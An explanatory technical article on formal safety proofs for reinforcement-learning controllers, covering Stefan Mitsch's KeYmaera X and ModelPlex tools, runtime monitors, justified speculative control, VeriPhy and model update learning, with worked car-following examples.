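# Formal safety proofs for learned controllers: Stefan Mitsch's verification tools and their use in reinforcement learning

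## Proving a controller safe and turning the proof into a runtime check

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by having it try actions and favor those that bring higher numerical rewards. This doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe, because the controller must try actions during training to learn their rewards, and it may later meet situations unlike any it trained on. Formal verification can provide that guarantee. An engineer writes a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings, then proves that no run of the model ends in, say, a collision. The proof covers infinitely many situations, but only those within the model. Mitsch (2018) warns in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* that every model deviates from the real world somewhere, and that the proof carries over only to real systems that fit the model.

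Stefan Mitsch, a computer scientist at DePaul University in Chicago, co-developed two tools that connect such proofs to running machines. KeYmaera X, which he published in 2015 with Nathan Fulton, André Platzer and two others, is a theorem prover for physical systems under software control. ModelPlex turns a finished proof into checks that run alongside the machine. Mitsch and Platzer introduced the method in *ModelPlex* (2014), and their longer version of the paper (2016) made the derivation of the checks fully automatic. The two papers that brought these tools into reinforcement learning, in 2018 and 2019, are by Fulton and Platzer alone. Mitsch's link to that work is less direct. His curriculum vitae lists Fulton's 2018 doctoral thesis under committee service and mentoring.

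Mitsch earned his doctorate at Johannes Kepler University Linz, spent most of the years from 2012 to 2023 at Carnegie Mellon University, and then moved to DePaul University. His staff page there, *Stefan Mitsch*, lists verified reinforcement learning as one of his research areas. From 2018 to 2023 he worked on a project for the US defence research agency DARPA on monitoring and constraining learning algorithms, and from 2020 he led one for the US Federal Railroad Administration on guarantees for train control with learned components.

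### The safety claim and its proof

Cars and trains are hybrid systems: software makes decisions at separate moments while physical quantities change continuously. Differential dynamic logic, dL for short, is the logic in which KeYmaera X users write models of hybrid systems and prove them safe. A safety claim in dL usually has this form:

`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain how to prove a controller safe and turn the proof into a runtime check, using a deliberately oversimplified car. The car moves along a line, and its position p must stay above zero. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and runs at least once every T seconds.

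| Part | Meaning | In the car example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `init` | what holds at the start | T > 0 and p > 0 |
| `→` | if the left side is true, so is the right | |
| `[ … ]` | after every possible run of the program inside | |
| `ctrl` | the controller's decision | `v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)` |
| `;` | and then | |
| `plant` | the physical motion until the next decision | `t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}` |
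| `*` after the parenthesis | repeat any number of times, including zero | |
| `safe` | what must hold afterwards | p > 0 |

In the `ctrl` row, `v := *` picks any real number as the velocity, and the question mark introduces a test that discards the run if the condition fails. In the `plant` row, position changes at rate v while a clock t runs. The motion can stop at any moment and must stop by the time t reaches T, so the square brackets require p > 0 between decisions too.

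The `ctrl` program is a control envelope, which describes all the actions proved safe in each state and leaves open which one to take. Suppose p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s. At −15 m/s, the car would travel up to 7.5 m before the next guaranteed decision and still have at least 2.5 m left, so this velocity passes the test. At −25 m/s, the car could end up 2.5 m past the line, so the test fails. The envelope allows any velocity above −20 m/s, and a single proof covers both cautious and aggressive controllers that stay within that limit.

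The proof uses a loop invariant because a trip of unlimited length can't be checked cycle by cycle. The invariant is a condition J that holds at the start and after every control cycle, and that implies safety. The proof in KeYmaera X then splits into three smaller ones: `init → J`, `J → [ctrl; plant] J` and `J → safe`. For the car, J is T > 0 and p > 0, which makes the first and third immediate. For the second, suppose p > 0 and the controller has picked a v with p + Tv > 0. After t seconds, with t no larger than T, the car is at p + tv, which lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so p + tv is too. One cycle therefore preserves J, and so does any number of cycles.

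(It is a peculiarity of this car that J adds almost nothing to the safety condition. The car can change velocity instantly. A vehicle with real brakes needs an invariant that includes its stopping distance.)

The trustworthiness of such a proof depends on the program that checks it. According to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, KeYmaera X has a core of under 2,000 lines on which soundness depends. The proof search, invariant generator and user interface are outside that core, so a bug in one of them can make a proof attempt fail but can't make KeYmaera X accept a false claim. Researchers have also checked the rules of dL in two independent provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. However, the dL rules reduce a claim to formulas about real numbers, and KeYmaera X relies on outside solvers, Mathematica or Z3, for those. It can require a checkable certificate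 for the solver's result, but in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity.

### Two monitors from one proof

ModelPlex derives one runtime check that a neural network stays inside the envelope and another that a real car moves as the equation describes, because neither comes with a proof.

The obvious check would be the safety condition itself, and it comes too late. A car at 10 m satisfies p > 0 while setting off at −25 m/s, and the first alarm sounds when it has crossed the line. ModelPlex instead checks whether the verified model could have produced the change from the old state to the new one. With p, v and t for the old values and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the new, the condition in dL is:

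`⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run". A car computer cannot evaluate this quickly, because it contains a free choice and a differential equation, so ModelPlex simplifies it beforehand, by proof. The free choice turns into "there is some v", and the test contributes p + Tv > 0. The differential equation gives way to its solution: after some duration s between 0 and T, the position is p + vs. The new values then settle which v and which s are meant, namely v⁺ and t⁺. Substituting them leaves the model monitor, which has the same pattern as the one Mitsch and Platzer derive for a water tank:

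`p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p + v⁺t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T`

Stopping after the clock reset, before any motion, gives the controller monitor:

`p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p ∧ t⁺ = 0`

Only arithmetic on known numbers is left to do while the car drives.

The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. It rejects −25 m/s, and a fallback controller, a simple one that has been proved safe, takes over. In this example, the fallback can set v to zero, which passes the test whenever p > 0. In later work, VeriPhy compiles the monitor to machine code, and justified speculative control uses it to restrict a learner.

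The model monitor can only check a motion after it has happened. If the car starts at 10 m and drives at −15 m/s for 0.4 s, the model predicts p = 4 m. A reading of 3.5 m violates the monitor, even though the car is still well clear of the line. The alarm is justified because the reading, if accurate, means that the car covered 6.5 m and moved about 8% faster than commanded. At −19 m/s, which the envelope permits, the same 8% excess would carry the car 10.3 m in half a second and over the line.

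Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every consecutive pair of observations passes the model monitor, then every observed state is safe. During operation, the monitor tests the proof's assumption that the model's equations allow everything the real environment does after a permitted action. When the test fails, it may already be too late to keep the system safe, so ModelPlex also offers a prediction monitor, which checks a command in advance against all deviations up to a stated size. With a bound of 10% on the velocity error, it would reject a command of −19 m/s at 10 m. Someone has to supply that bound, and no guarantee is possible for a system that can deviate arbitrarily far from its model.

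### Noisy sensors and hidden quantities

The 3.5 m reading may also have come from a car at 4 m whose sensor was off by half a metre. The model monitor above requires exact equality, so with any real sensor it would fail on almost every cycle, and the fallback controller would do most of the driving. Loosening the equality by hand would stop the false alarms, but the theorem would no longer apply to the monitor, because it covers the formula derived from the verified model. The model therefore has to include the sensor noise, and the safety proof has to succeed for that model.

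In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) do this for sensors that are never off by more than a known amount Δ. In the proof, the controller has to be safe for *every* true position consistent with a reading. For the car with reading p̂, that means at least p̂ − Δ + Tv > 0, and their theorem requires some further margin because the next reading may also be off. At runtime, the monitor checks only that *some* true position is consistent with both readings. Each reading can be off by Δ, so the second may differ from the prediction by up to 2Δ. If the prediction is 4 m and Δ is 0.2 m, the monitor accepts anything from 3.6 to 4.4 m, so a reading of 3.5 m still raises an alarm. If Δ is 0.3 m, the same reading passes. A less accurate sensor therefore forces the car to stay farther from the line and lets larger deviations go unnoticed.

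Small errors can also add up when a monitor compares only neighbouring readings. Over n steps the true value may drift from the prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1), or 6.6 m after ten steps with Δ at 0.3 m. Mitsch and Platzer therefore keep a running estimate, an interval for the true value that summarises all the readings so far in two numbers. In their example, one aircraft measures the constant speed of another. The monitor that compares neighbouring readings misses two steps of drift and reacts only to a larger jump on the next, while the monitor with the running estimate detects the drift itself.

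Some quantities cannot be measured directly. When a car's wheels slip, for example, its computer has the acceleration it commanded but cannot measure the actual acceleration. The monitor then checks whether a disturbance within the modelled bound could explain the sensor readings. In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly, including steps with such disturbances. With noisy sensors on a water tank, 6% of the steps that raised no alarm should have raised one, and 7% of the steps that were in order raised a false alarm. The theorems also assume that the sensors work to specification, with errors of at most Δ. Mitsch and Platzer leave the detection of broken sensors to sensor fusion, which cross-checks several sensors against each other.

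### Who writes the model and the envelope

So far we have taken the test p + Tv > 0 as given. It is easy to find for the toy car, but for a real system an expert usually writes the envelope by hand, and most first attempts are wrong. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) observe in *CESAR* that engineers are good at listing the possible actions and describing the machine, but that working out exactly when each action is safe is much harder. Mitsch co-authored the paper, which appeared at a conference in 2024. Its method takes a model with those conditions left blank and fills them in.

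Their main example is a train at position p with speed v that must not pass a point e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller gets a turn at least every T seconds. CESAR finds that the train is controllable at all only if e − p > v²/2B, which is the stopping distance. Braking is always permissible. Accelerating is permissible if

`e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B`

which is the distance covered during one more cycle of acceleration plus the stopping distance from the higher speed. At 20 m/s, with B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train needs more than 200 m to be safe and more than about 230 m to be allowed to speed up.

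CESAR finds the envelope by treating control as a game against the environment. The ideal envelope contains every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. dL's extension to games can express that set exactly, but the expression contains an unbounded loop, and a train's controller has no time to solve a game between two decisions. CESAR therefore restricts the controller's strategies. It first computes the states from which repeating one action forever is enough to stay safe, then allows a limited number of switches between actions. This restriction can only shrink the envelope, so the result is still safe. In the train example, the envelope doesn't shrink at all, because if braking forever does not save the train, no other strategy will. CESAR also requires the envelope to allow at least one action in every state of the invariant, since otherwise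 a controller could obey the envelope and still reach a state where no action is allowed. The main limit is the computation time for real arithmetic, which grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of the problem.

In *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent, Mitsch and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to models in which the environment also makes moves, and to goals that the controller must eventually reach. An envelope that only ensures safety would allow a train to stay in the station forever. Their method gives every decision point a formula for the states from which the controller can still win, and permits an action only if it leads to states that satisfy the next formula. In a small example, x must stay positive while the environment lets it change at rate v for any length of time. The controller can either add a number a to v any number of times, or lower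 v by 1 and choose a new a. The resulting envelope permits the first option if v ≥ 0 or a > 0, and the second only if v ≥ 1. Kabra and colleagues prove that a most permissive envelope always exists, though the versions that a controller can check quickly may be stricter.

Somebody still has to write the equations that synthesis starts from. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, including Mitsch (2025), called this step a bottleneck and tested whether language models can do it. They gave three OpenAI models 20 hard undergraduate problems about motion, in plain English, and asked for a formal model of each. KeYmaera X's parser checked the syntax and returned any errors for up to three repairs. A second program then checked whether the formal model implied the textbook answer. With solved examples in the prompt and the best of five attempts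 counted, GPT-4o succeeded on 20% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and o3 on 70%. All three have since been superseded, so the 70% is a baseline from early 2025.

On the six problems that no model solved, the best attempts may have been correct but were too complicated for the checker, for instance because the equations contained square roots. The checker can catch errors that are easy to overlook. In a worked example about average speed, one plausible formalization let every phase of the journey last zero seconds, so any answer counted as correct. Even after this was fixed, the textbook's solution held only under assumptions the book had not stated, such as a distance greater than zero.

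The experiment could catch such mistakes because each problem came with a known answer. For a new machine, which has no such answer, Kabra and colleagues suggest validating the model in test runs by comparing instrument measurements with the equations' predictions.

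## Training a controller that may take only actions proved safe

A control envelope often allows several actions, and the safety proof doesn't show which is most useful. For example, a car that brakes whenever it can will never hit the car ahead, but it will fall behind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) lets a learner choose among the actions the envelope allows. Its method, justified speculative control (JSC), works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the list of actions the algorithm chooses from.

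### The algorithm and its theorem

Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The model monitor checks whether the verified model allows the last change of state, given the action that preceded it.
2. If the model allows it, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts in the current state.
3. If the model does not allow it, the learner chooses among all actions.
4. The environment responds, and the learner updates its estimates from the new state and the reward.

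The free choice in step 3 is the "speculative" part. Fulton and Platzer consider it justified because the model that ruled out the other actions has just made a wrong prediction.

Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the learner never reaches an unsafe state during training if four conditions hold. The formula `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe` must have a valid proof, and training must start in a state that satisfies `init`. The model must also be accurate, meaning that whenever `ctrl` permits an action, the environment responds with one of the motions that `plant` allows. Finally, the learner must observe the full state directly, so the theorem does not cover sensor error.

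The argument shows that each permitted action preserves the loop invariant J. Suppose J holds and the learner takes a permitted action. Since the model is accurate, it includes the motion that follows, so J still holds at the next decision. That motion also satisfies the model monitor, so the learner remains restricted to permitted actions and the same reasoning applies to its next action. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among these actions, so it covers an untrained learner choosing at random as well as a trained controller. Step 3 never occurs under the theorem's premises, so the theorem covers only the restricted learner and gives no guarantee for speculation.

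JSC needs two more things in practice. First, every state the learner reaches must have at least one permitted action, a property that CESAR builds into its envelopes. Without it, the theorem still holds, but only because the formal learning process ends when no action is permitted, whereas a real car would keep moving. Second, the policy (the rule from states to actions that engineers extract after training) needs a fallback policy known to be safe. Training rarely visits every state, so the extracted policy may be arbitrary in some of them. Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to extracted policies that have such a fallback.

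### Following another car

The example in the paper is adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. The model has two main quantities, the gap r between the cars and the relative velocity w, which is negative while the gap shrinks. The follower can do three things:

- It can open the gap at rate A, by braking. The model always permits this.
- It can close the gap at rate B, if the test below succeeds.
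- It can keep the relative velocity as it is, if that velocity is zero.

Stopping an approach takes a distance of w²/2A, so the invariant is r ≥ w²/2A. Closing is permissible if the gap after T more seconds would still be large enough for the higher speed of approach:

`r + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/2A`

If A = B = 2 m/s², T = 1 s, and the gap is shrinking at 4 m/s, a 20 m gap falls to 15 m after one second and is then shrinking at 6 m/s. Reducing that closing speed to zero takes 9 m, so the controller monitor accepts the action. A 12 m gap would fall to 7 m, which is less than the 9 m needed, so the monitor rejects the action.

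The test at the end of the cycle is enough because the surplus r − w²/2A, the distance left over once the approach has stopped, can't dip below zero during the cycle if it is zero or more at both ends. While the gap opens at rate A, both terms change by the same amount, so the surplus stays constant. While the gap closes at rate B, the surplus follows a curve that bends downward, so it can't dip below zero between two moments at which it is zero or more. The invariant guarantees that the surplus is zero or more at the start of the cycle, and the test checks that it still is at the end.

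Fulton and Platzer trained two learners in a simulation that matched this model, one with JSC and one without. Both used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run reward for every pair of state and action. Afterwards they started each learned policy from every state in which a crash was still avoidable. A run could end in a crash, in the follower falling so far behind that it lost the lead car, or in steady following. In a second version of the experiment, a disturbance reduced the gap by 2 units with a probability of 5%. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

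| Environment | Learner | Crash | Fell behind | Steady |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| matches the model | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| matches the model | ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbance | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbance | ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

As the theorem predicts, the JSC learner never crashed in the environment that matched the model, even after only 1,000 steps. It was much less successful at following the lead car, which it lost in about 96% of the 12,848 starting states in each row. The paper's text says JSC fell behind less often than ordinary learning, but its table shows JSC falling behind more than five times as often. JSC did produce more steady runs, 473 against 72.

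A policy that only opened the gap would also have had no crashes, so the lack of crashes alone doesn't show good driving. The ordinary learner was also a weak baseline because it had little training. With three actions, 12,848 states make about 38,500 table entries, so 100,000 steps give each entry fewer than three tries on average. The experiment confirms that the restriction works, but it can't show how a well-trained learner would perform under it. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary.

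### When the model turns out to be wrong

With the 5% disturbance, JSC had between three and seven crashes, depending on the length of training. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of them to the disturbance. They also tried a variant in which the learner, once off the model, earns reward for getting back to it. For this they turn the model monitor's yes-or-no answer into a number, the distance between what the model predicted and what happened, and reward the learner for making it small. At 5% disturbance the variant had two crashes and plain JSC three. At 25% it was 16 against 18, and at 50% it was 34 against 41. The paper gives a single count for each setting, so a difference of seven could well be chance. (The slides of Fulton and Platzer's talk have 24 instead of 34, which would make the advantage considerably larger.)

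The slides use a picture of an obstacle missing from the model to show why the learner may choose any action when something has gone wrong. The action that the model classes as safe leads straight into the obstacle, so a learner confined to "safe" actions might have no way around it. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), a review of their own work, Fulton and Platzer describe this free choice as a best-effort attempt, and concede in a footnote that the safety guarantee is lost unless the deviations from the model are bounded.

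The argument is convincing for a hidden obstacle, where the list of permitted actions may be worthless. But the model monitor's check also fails when the deviation is small, or even favorable. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 10 m, shrinking at 4 m/s, but the actual gap is 12 m, which is safer. Because the prediction was wrong, JSC lifts the restriction, and the learner may now close the gap faster, which the controller monitor would have refused. One second later the gap is 7 m and shrinking at 6 m/s, so a crash is unavoidable if the car behaves as modelled from then on. If the restriction had stayed in force, the car could have stopped closing the gap with 8 m to spare.

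The system may also remain unsafe after the model monitor holds again. This follows from the definitions but is not a result in the paper. Suppose the gap is 5 m and shrinking at 4 m/s. Stopping the approach takes 4 m, so the state is safe. A disturbance then cuts the gap to 3 m. The learner chooses the action for opening the gap, which is the best one available. The car responds as modelled, so the model monitor holds at the next check. The controller monitor also accepts the action, because the model permits it in every state. After one second, however, the gap is zero and the cars are still approaching at 2 m/s.

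No controller could have prevented this crash after the disturbance. Troublingly, both monitors keep passing until the crash. Each checks only a single step, and a correct step guarantees safety only if it starts from a state inside the invariant. An engineer could detect the problem by also checking the invariant, r ≥ w²/2A, before trusting the monitors again.

Sensor noise makes the choice even more serious, because a model monitor that requires exact equality would constantly raise false alarms, and under JSC as published, those alarms would leave the learner almost always unrestricted.

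### Overriding the learner with a fallback controller

The other way to use the monitors is to let the learner propose any action and have a fallback controller replace any that fail the controller monitor. Bohrer, Tan, Mitsch and colleagues (2018) built VeriPhy, a tool chain for this. The monitored controller can be any program in any language. Bohrer and colleagues prove that the fallback's action passes the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the loop invariant. If the model monitor fails, VeriPhy leaves the control loop and raises an alarm. The user's own code may then attempt a recovery, but without proof that it will succeed.

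VeriPhy's main contribution is to extend the guarantee to the machine code. A dL proof is about exact real numbers, which a processor can't store, so VeriPhy computes with pairs of 32-bit integers that enclose the true value. When two of these intervals overlap, the result of comparing the values is unknown, and VeriPhy treats it as a violation. A compiler for the language CakeML then translates the checks into machine code that is proved to behave like the source program. Proofs therefore cover every step from the model to a program for ARM or x64 processors.

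Some components are still trusted without proof, including the solvers for real arithmetic, a hand-written parser, the cores of two general-purpose theorem provers, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. The supervised controller must also be unable to write to the memory of the program that supervises it.

VeriPhy also addresses the problem of exact equality. Its model monitor checks an inequality that already occurs in the safety proof, rather than comparing the robot's position with a single predicted value, so the theorem still applies. For a robot that drives toward a wall at speed v, with at most ε seconds between decisions, the monitor checks at time t that the distance d is at least v(ε − t), which is enough for the rest of the cycle. A robot that moves a little more slowly than commanded passes this check but would fail an exact one.

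Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a small wheeled robot that started 75 cm from an obstacle and had a top speed of 25 cm/s. They gave it a faulty controller that sped up just before the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. In other runs an obstacle moved toward the robot, which the model does not allow for, and the model monitor detected the violation.

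Mitsch then worked on applying the same idea to trained networks on a full-sized vehicle. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) wanted a network to steer a US Army off-road vehicle through a series of waypoints, each with a location, a heading and a speed limit. They described the vehicle by the centers of its tightest left and right turns instead of its position and velocity. In the usual coordinates, the formulas had been so large that attempts to simplify them with the algebra program Mathematica took hours.

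With KeYmaera X they proved two theorems about this model. The first is that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, from which it can still reach the waypoint. The second is that in every safe state, either the vehicle has arrived or some steering choice is safe until a future deadline. The second theorem thus proves that a permitted action exists, which JSC assumes. However, it sets no minimum time until the deadline, and that time may become arbitrarily short near the edge of the safe region. This suits the model, where the controller can react at any instant, but not a computer that decides at fixed intervals.

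The formal work also helped with training. The reward was based on how far the two turning centers were from their target positions, which combines errors in location and heading. In a simple simulation, the network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a better simulator. The Army's testers then reported that the retrained network kept the vehicle closer to the planned path than the existing controller did, but that the vehicle did not feel sufficiently under control at high speed.

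The safety net worked in the simple simulation but was not carried over to the real vehicle, because its proof assumes that steering takes effect instantly, which is too far from how the vehicle behaves. The network that impressed the testers therefore drove without verified protection. Extending the proof would take a lot of work. The existing one took several person-months and was at least four times as large as the proof for an earlier safety net in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), which Mitsch co-authored with Bohrer, Tan and others.

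Both VeriPhy and JSC prevent unsafe actions while the model is accurate, but neither guarantees anything if the model fails arbitrarily. They differ in how the system responds when the model is wrong. For small deviations, a fallback seems the better default, because an action with a safety margin often remains safe when the model is slightly off, as in the example with the 12 m gap. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their monitor checks short-term and long-term safety separately. A car may temporarily lose its long-term guarantee if it stays safe in the short term while a fallback controller steers it back. They report that this kept a simulated racing car clear of obstacles and the edge of the track.

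### Comparison with other shields

Researchers in reinforcement learning call any such layer between learner and environment a shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 papers with hard safety guarantees and sorts them by how they handle unsafe actions. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Action replacement substitutes a safe action after the learner has chosen an unsafe one, such as an action from a fallback controller. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the learner chose. The survey classes JSC as masking, while VeriPhy's override would count as replacement.

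The choice between a mask and a fallback affects learning as well as safety. With a mask, the learner explores the permitted actions in its usual way. With a fallback, it experiences the fallback action more often than it would have chosen it, and the designer has to decide whether it learns from the action it proposed or the one that was carried out. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, which included balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone, all three approaches tested were safe, and replacing unsafe actions performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty to the reward for each intervention improved the results further.

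The benchmark did not include JSC, so this is only weak evidence against it. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a form of masking that requires the safe actions to form a box with the same center as the box of all actions. JSC has no such restriction, but it needs a short list of actions to check one by one. Fulton and Platzer name continuous actions as future work. According to the survey, the whole approach is also inapplicable without a model that covers everything relevant to safety. By that standard, only the restricted half of JSC is provably safe reinforcement learning.

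Other shields differ mainly in where their knowledge of the environment comes from. An early and influential design, by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, uses temporal logic, which describes the order in which events may happen, and builds the shield by automatically searching a finite set of states. This avoids a manual proof, but according to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of states. A dL proof covers infinitely many positions and speeds with one formula. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment but relies on a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

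Few people who train controllers use shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to a lack of software connecting shield construction with standard training tools, and extends a program called Tempest to provide that connection. Even with better software, a shield still needs a model of the system. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, point out that shields derived from dL proofs have so far required an accurate model of every aspect of the system that matters for safety. If engineers have only a conservative model, the shield can restrict the controller far more than safety requires.

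## Keeping the guarantee when the model or the sensing is uncertain

Justified speculative control relies on a single verified model, and its guarantee no longer holds if that model is wrong. But engineers often know roughly how a model might be wrong. For example, the brakes may be weaker than specified, or an obstacle may start to move. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) use this knowledge before deployment to turn one verified model into several, each with its own proof. At runtime, the learner takes only actions that are safe under all of these models, and drops any model that its observations contradict.

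### Changing a model together with its proof

The differential equations in a dL model are assumptions about the world, and the controller's tests follow from those equations and the safety condition. If an engineer changes the equations, the tests usually have to change too, and the old proof no longer applies. A verification-preserving model update changes the equations, tests and proof together. It takes a dL formula and the script that proves it, and produces a new formula and its proof script. The scripts are written in Bellerophon, a KeYmaera X proof language that Fulton and Mitsch developed with two colleagues.

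Fulton and Platzer describe five such updates:

- **Automatic parameter instantiation** detects which symbols in a model are parameters, such as the maximum braking force, and puts measured values in their place.
- **Replacing worst-case bounds** substitutes a closer approximation for a worst-case value and adds a proof that the approximation is still a valid bound.
- **Adding a disturbance** puts a noise term into the equations and adjusts the controller's tests and the proof to allow for it.
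- **Setting an obstacle in motion** makes a fixed point move, for example in a circle. The controller must then keep clear of the whole circle.
- **Learning linear dynamics** needs no initial model. It searches for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, then derives a controller and a proof from them.

In the last case, the proof shows that the controller is safe for the equations found, but only the data support the equations themselves.

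Engineers can also chain updates. In their 2018 review, Fulton and Platzer suggest applying every available update to every model for a fixed number of rounds. The guarantee then requires only that some chain of updates leads from an initial model to an accurate one. This work is best done at design time, because the updates and their proofs take a lot of computation.

### Acting safely under several models

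Model update learning starts with a finite set of verified models, each with a controller monitor and a model monitor. Every control cycle begins with two steps:

1. The algorithm drops each model whose model monitor rejects the last change of state.
2. The learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining models accept.
The rest of the cycle is the same as in justified speculative control. The learner gains freedom as models drop out, because fewer monitors restrict it.

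The safety theorem guarantees that the learner never reaches an unsafe state if the starting set contains an accurate model. Every action must pass that model's controller monitor, so the argument for a single model still applies, and the other models can only rule out more actions. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that all remaining models allow, since the learner could otherwise be left with no permitted action. This assumption can fail even if each model has a safe action of its own, for instance when one model requires braking and another requires accelerating.

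Fulton and Platzer also prove that the algorithm never drops the accurate model, whose model monitor accepts everything the environment does. Wrong models may also stay in the set, because the learner may never try an action that would show they are wrong. Fulton and Platzer therefore add an active version, which compares the models' predictions for each safe action. With a preset probability, it requires an action that will rule out at least one model. They prove that the probability that this version has dropped a given wrong model approaches 1, provided that every state offers an action that is safe under all models and distinguishes the wrong model from the accurate one.

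That condition is demanding, and their counterexample shows what can happen without it. A quantity x changes at an unknown rate, which is either 0, 5 or x itself. The controller can set x to 1 only at the very start, but can set it to 0 at any time. Suppose the true rate is 0. Starting from 1 would rule out both wrong models. Starting from 0 would rule out only the rate of 5, because x stays at 0 under the other two models. Since either choice rules out a model, the active version may start from 0, and it can then never tell the remaining two apart.

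### A car with unknown actuator strength

The car-following model shows how this works in numbers. Suppose the actual relative acceleration is p times the commanded one, and p is either 0.5 or 1. As before, A = B = 2 m/s², T = 1 s, and the gap is shrinking at 4 m/s. The gap is now 16 m, and the learner may want to close it faster:

| After one second of closing | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
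| Gap | 11 m | 11.5 m |
| Closing speed | 6 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Distance needed to stop the approach | 9 m | 12.5 m |
| Controller monitor | accepts | rejects |

Weaker actuators close the gap more gently, but they also weaken the braking that must follow, so the learner can't close the gap while p = 0.5 remains in the set.

Both models permit opening the gap, and doing so at full strength for one second is enough to distinguish them. The relative velocity goes from −4 m/s to −2 m/s if p = 1, and to −3 m/s if p = 0.5. If the car measures −2 m/s, the model with p = 0.5 is ruled out, and the learner may close the gap the next time it is 16 m and shrinking at 4 m/s. Keeping the relative velocity constant, which the model permits when that velocity is zero, would not distinguish the models, since p times zero is zero. In such a state the active version prefers one of the other actions.

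Now suppose the true p is 0.3. After one second of opening, the relative velocity is −3.4 m/s. Neither model predicted this, so the algorithm drops both. In the published listing, an action is available if every model in the set allows it. When the set is empty, this condition always holds, so every action becomes available. This is a deduction from the listing; Fulton and Platzer do not report it. Their safety theorem excludes this case because it requires the starting set to contain an accurate model.

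The gap is now 12.3 m, and opening it at full strength would stop the approach within about 9.6 m. If the learner instead closes the gap for one second, 8.6 m remain and the gap is again shrinking at 4 m/s. Stopping the approach would then take 13.3 m, so a crash is unavoidable. The controller monitor for p = 0.5, which had applied until the set became empty, would have rejected this action.

In the 2018 review, Fulton and Platzer recommend that a system with no models left use an unverified model only as a last resort. The listing does not include this step. A safer default would be to hand control to a fallback controller, which in this example would open the gap and stop the approach with about 2.7 m to spare.

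A moderate true value of p, such as 0.7, or a slightly noisy velocity sensor would also empty the set, unless the engineer includes models that allow a range of disturbances and measurement errors.

### Experiments with model update learning

Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on adaptive cruise control with an unknown factor p, which they drew at random for each episode and kept constant throughout it. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. Model update learning had no safety violations, while the older method, justified speculative control, crashed 204 times, or about once in every five episodes. Model update learning also collected substantially more reward.

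The older method had to use a model without the factor p, while the new method's set of models included the right one. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a suitable set of models, but it doesn't test what happens when no model in the set is accurate.

In a second task, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it and then passes a crosswalk, where a pedestrian may stay on the sidewalk or step into the road. Each part has its own models, so the algorithm restores the full set when the car moves from one part to the next. This is safe if every state in which one part can end is a safe starting state for the next. Fulton and Platzer present the task as a demonstration and give no crash counts for it.

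Both simulations used a conservative discretized version of the hybrid models. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C output into Python, so the proofs don't cover the code that ran. They point out that VeriPhy could close this gap.

### Learning from camera images

In these simulations, the learner received the exact positions of the cars. A real vehicle has to estimate them from sensor data such as camera images. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) train a separate object detector to do this before reinforcement learning begins. The controller monitor uses the detected positions, while the learner receives the whole image. The detector therefore needs to find only the objects that matter for safety, and the learner can learn from the image which other objects bring rewards.

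When the learner attempts an unsafe action, the system replaces it with a safe one chosen at random. Hunt and colleagues prefer this to a fixed replacement because if an unsafe action were always replaced by the same safe one, the learner could not tell the two apart and would have no reason to avoid the unsafe one. They prove that learning is safe, and that an algorithm that would otherwise converge to the best policy converges to the best safe policy.

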